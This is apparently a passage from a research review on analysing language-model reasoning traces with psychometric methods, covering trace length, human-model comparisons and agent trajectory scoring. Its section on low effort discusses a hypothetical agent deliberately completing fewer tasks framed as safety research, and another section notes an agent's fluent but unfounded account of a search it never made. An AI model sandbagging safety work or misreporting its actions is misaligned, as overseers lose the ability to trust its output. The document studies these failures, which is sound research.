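| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 26 | 37 | 12 | 11 | 12,931 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 13 | 66 | 1 | 3 | 2,649 |
| o3-mini, final response only | 32 | 35 | 1 | 5 | 1,027 |

Qwen3-32B explores and checks far more when it reasons before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini also reasons, but its trace is hidden and its final response contains almost no exploration, so someone coding only that response would miss most of the process.

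The second model in the table is a small one that developers trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its mix of episodes is close to DeepSeek-R1's, but its answers are much worse. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a broader set of problems, the small model was right 36% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 84%. A model can evidently learn the outward form of expert reasoning without learning to reason equally well, so a good mix of episodes is poor evidence of skill.

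### Transitions between states

Researchers can also let a computer find the categories. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), it grouped similar reasoning steps and then estimated how often each group followed each other group:

P(i, j) = moves from group i to group j / all moves from group i

This is simpler than a hidden Markov model because each step's group is already known. Groups of steps that set up the problem came mostly at the start, and groups that drew results together came at the end. The researchers take this order as evidence of meaningful phases of reasoning, but the evidence is weak because a worked solution in a textbook would show the same order.

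*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies a hidden-state model to a language model's activations instead of its words. The researchers record the activations at the end of each sentence and assume that a hidden state determines how the activations change from one sentence to the next. This could distinguish two sentences that read alike but come from different internal states, though the researchers still have to interpret those states.

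### Does a longer trace mean a better answer?

Li and colleagues used the episodes to predict which of 500 traces from five models had correct answers. Traces that went from exploring to monitoring were more often correct (a coefficient of +0.41). Traces with a large share of exploration were more often wrong (−0.54), as were longer responses (−0.36).

The prediction did not include each problem's difficulty, which could explain much of this. Hard problems make a model explore more, write more and fail more. The invented results below show how misleading the overall pattern can be.

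| Problem | Short traces: correct / total | Long traces: correct / total |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 / 80 (90%) | 19 / 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 / 20 (20%) | 24 / 80 (30%) |
| Both | 76 / 100 (76%) | 43 / 100 (43%) |

Long traces do better than short ones on each problem but much worse overall, because most of them come from the hard problem. Goldhammer and colleagues' model of time on task adjusted for problem difficulty. With an AI model, researchers can instead run the same problem many times and compare the long and short traces.

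The coefficient of −0.36 therefore doesn't show that writing more hurts, or whether the effect changes direction with difficulty, as it did for people. There is some reason to expect that it does, because the kind of text in a response varies with difficulty. Verification made up 56% of Qwen3-32B's response on 50 primary-school problems, compared with 11% on competition problems. A long trace may be mostly repeated checks if the problem is easy, and mostly analysis and calculation if it is hard.

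Trace length also depends on how developers trained the model. Li and colleagues studied three methods for shortening traces. One cut the small model's average from 9,897 tokens to 2,437 and reduced the share of verification from 11% to 7%. Another cut the average to 5,312 tokens, with verification at 10%. Two models' traces may therefore differ in length because one developer penalised long answers. Comparing them would then be like comparing the response times of two people when only one has a time limit.

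*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) counts length among the strong existing predictors of correctness, but leaves open whether long traces reflect real computation or just verbosity. The researchers propose a measure based on how activations change across the text and the layers of the network. This measure changed systematically when they varied how much reasoning the tasks demanded. Embretson called this kind of evidence construct representation, and a raw token count lacks it.

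To test whether trace length corresponds to human response time, researchers would need to measure both on the same problems and check whether the problems that take people longest also produce the longest traces. A strong correlation would show that the same problems are demanding for people and models, but not that both use the extra effort in the same way.

### Models and people on the same problems

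The first version of Kargupta and colleagues' study compared 171,485 traces from 17 models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. The news site The Decoder reported its main conclusion, that people use more abstraction than the models and monitor their own thinking more.

A revised version has 192,212 traces from 18 models and a much better comparison with people. For that comparison, the researchers wrote 30 problems, ranging from arithmetic stories to open-ended cases, and collected 1,346 recordings from 236 people and one trace per problem from each of 15 models. GPT-4.1 scored every transcript from 0 (absent) to 2 (present) on 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification and working backwards from a goal. The researchers had developed the scoring instructions on a pilot set of human transcripts coded by two people. Good agreement on those transcripts would not guarantee that the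 scoring works equally well on model traces.

Most of the original contrast disappeared. After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces, including abstraction (0.79 for models, 0.49 for people) and evaluation of progress (0.94 and 0.61). People still showed more awareness of their circumstances and slightly more of their own abilities. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because people who speak aloud tend to leave out steps they do automatically, while a model's trace is written text.

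The table shows how much higher each element scored in correct responses than in incorrect ones.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | +0.79 | +0.17 |
| Forward reasoning from known facts | +0.86 | +0.54 |
| Verification of steps | +0.24 | +0.58 |
| Evaluation of progress | +0.13 | +0.60 |

When people failed, their reasoning usually became less coherent, but the models' failed traces remained almost as coherent as their successful ones. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models write locally consistent text by default, which can hide a failure from anyone who judges a trace by how well it reads. However, the models' correct traces already scored 1.94, so the scale had little room to separate good coherence from excellent coherence. Some of the people may also have made little effort, which would lower both their coherence and their success.

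The link between verification and success may partly reflect the type of problem. The models' verification score was 0.76 lower on open-ended cases than on story problems. In the larger collection of problems, models were also right less often on cases (56%) than on stories (72%). Checking could therefore look helpful simply because models do more of it on problems they are good at. Judgments of success are also less certain for open-ended cases, because GPT-4.1 compared each response with a reference answer to decide whether it was right.

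Kargupta and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they turned the patterns found in successful traces into written advice and added it to the prompt. The five most capable models improved from 59.0% to 64.3%, but the five least capable got worse by 3.6 percentage points. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the experiment compared the advice only with no advice, so other careful instructions of similar length might have helped as much.

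### Models as experts and as examinees

Psychometricians have also begun to use traces when they design tests for people. A diagnostic test needs a Q-matrix, a table showing which skills each question requires. For example, to solve 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, a student has to separate the whole numbers from the fractions, borrow 1 from the 4 to get 3 16/12, subtract to get 1 9/12, and simplify to 1 3/4, so the row for this question would have a mark under all four skills.

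Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, asked four language models to solve such problems and label each step with the skill it used. They built a Q-matrix from the labels and compared it with one made by experts. The average overlap was 0.809 across 11 questions. When the models filled in the Q-matrix directly, without solving the problems, the average overlap was 0.877 and the results varied less from run to run.

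Asking for the reasoning thus made the tables less like the experts' table, but it let the researchers link a disagreement to a particular step and see, for example, that a labelling rule had caused it. The experts' table may itself be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also checked the tables against the answers of 536 human test-takers, and tables that overlapped with the experts' to a similar degree differed in how well they fitted those answers. The researchers treat each reasoning trace as a claim to check, rather than assuming that it describes the model's actual reasoning.

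*Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) tested a questionnaire that assesses AI models on nine dimensions, including "cognitive load" and "memory integration". A language model, DeepSeek-Chat V3, reads another model's response and answers six questions on each dimension.

An early version gave low marks for tool use even when the researchers had withheld the tools. On two dimensions, the answers to the six questions were almost unrelated. After several revisions, each tested on new responses, the internal consistency of the nine dimensions ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. With six questions per dimension, this corresponds to average correlations of about 0.36 to 0.66 between the answers.

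These revisions made the questionnaire more consistent, but one model answered all six questions about the same response, so a general impression could have influenced every answer. Consistency also can't show that a response's "cognitive load" score reflects anything that happened inside the model that wrote it. To show that, Doleh and colleagues would need separate evidence, such as whether the score rises when they change the task in a way that should raise the load.

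### Scoring what an agent did

An evaluator who has an agent's action log can check some facts without interpreting its reasoning. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, built an evaluation around this idea. The agent answers questions about an invented company by searching its emails, tickets and documents. A program scores the answer and also the trajectory, meaning the searches and documents that led to it. The overall score is

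score = (wₐ × answer + wₜ × trajectory) × (1 − v)²

The weights wₐ and wₜ add up to 1, and *v* is the share of actions that broke a rule, such as opening a file that the person in the question had no permission to see.

One question was whether anyone had created a certain kind of page on a certain day. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered no and gave a fluent explanation. The page did exist, but according to the log, the agent had never opened it. The answer, weighted 0.3, scored 0, and the trajectory, weighted 0.7, scored 0.273, for a total of 0.191. Two other language models judged the written response and gave it 0.90 and 0.85.

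This shows how little a reader can learn about a search from the agent's own account of it. The judges had not seen the log, so the result doesn't rule out that a language model can evaluate an agent's actions.

The log records which documents the agent requested, in what order, and what the tools returned. It is less ambiguous than a log of human activity, because a person may open a page without reading it, while a document that a tool returns normally becomes part of the model's input. The log still can't show whether a document affected the answer or why the agent didn't open another one. It also leaves out information from the model's training or prompt.

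The scoring rules can be wrong as well. Another question was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. The agent answered yes, partly because she had attended a meeting with the two colleagues involved. The answer key had no as the correct answer, because her department can't open meeting transcripts. But people can learn about a discussion without reading its transcript, so the key measures access to files more than knowledge. The program also counted seven violations in this run, but the reported total, 0.230, equals what the formula gives with no penalty.

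The overall results give further reason for caution. Flynt tested this one model on 96 questions, with and without access to the documents. Access lowered its answer score from 0.22 to 0.06 on questions about causes and from 0.49 to 0.36 on questions about missing records. The documents may have misled the model, or some keys may reject answers that a well-informed person would give, in which case a program that applies those keys perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

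Flynt describes other evaluations that look at actions for different purposes. TRAJECT-Bench, for instance, checks whether an agent chose the right tools, gave them the right inputs and used them in a workable order.

### Low effort in a model

An agent can also fail at a task it is able to do. A developer could test for this by giving the agent matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. The agent might, for example, complete 20% of the graded items when the work is described as safety research and 30% under the other description.

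This design can separate low effort from lack of ability, which PIAAC's time thresholds could not always do. If the tasks are well matched, lack of ability can't explain a difference between them. A time threshold might also miss low effort in a model, since a model can write a great deal without making progress.

The matched design can't identify which individual failures were caused by low effort, whereas a threshold, despite its faults, at least classifies each response. Out of 100 graded items, the model in this example would fail 70 under one description and 80 when they are described as safety work. Even if low effort caused all ten extra failures, they would make up only one in eight of the failures on safety work.

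"Low effort" is also an interpretation. Training might have made the model less likely to complete work described as safety research, or the description might have led it to misread what the tasks required. The two scores would look the same in either case.

### Few models and borrowed labels

Psychometric methods usually rely on large samples of people who differ from one another. Studies of AI have many traces but few models, and the models are often related. Of the 16 text models in Kargupta and colleagues' main analysis, one is DeepSeek-R1 and six are smaller models trained on its output. The order of the 28 elements by frequency was also almost the same across the models, with a correlation of 0.92.

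A simple formula shows why this matters. If *k* models have results that correlate at *r*, their average is only as informative as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent models. With 16 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 1.9. Running each model a thousand more times would give a more precise picture of those 16, but would say little more about models in general. Similarly, the 1,774 cases in Doleh and colleagues' final test are responses, so the patterns among them can't be read as differences between 1,774 minds.

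Researchers also have no agreed theory of what the traces record. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sets out three possibilities: reasoning happens mainly in the model's internal states, it happens mainly through the written text, or most of the benefit comes simply from more computation. Wang thinks current evidence favours the first but does not regard the question as settled for every task. If Wang is right, a coder who labels the sentences in a trace is describing a by-product of the reasoning.

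The labels come from studies of people. When a student says "wait, that can't be right", it usually means they have noticed a problem. A model may write the same words because they were common in its training data. To test this, Kargupta and colleagues suggest changing the result of a verification step and seeing whether the answer changes too. If it doesn't, the label "verification" describes the step's wording but not anything the model used to reach its answer.
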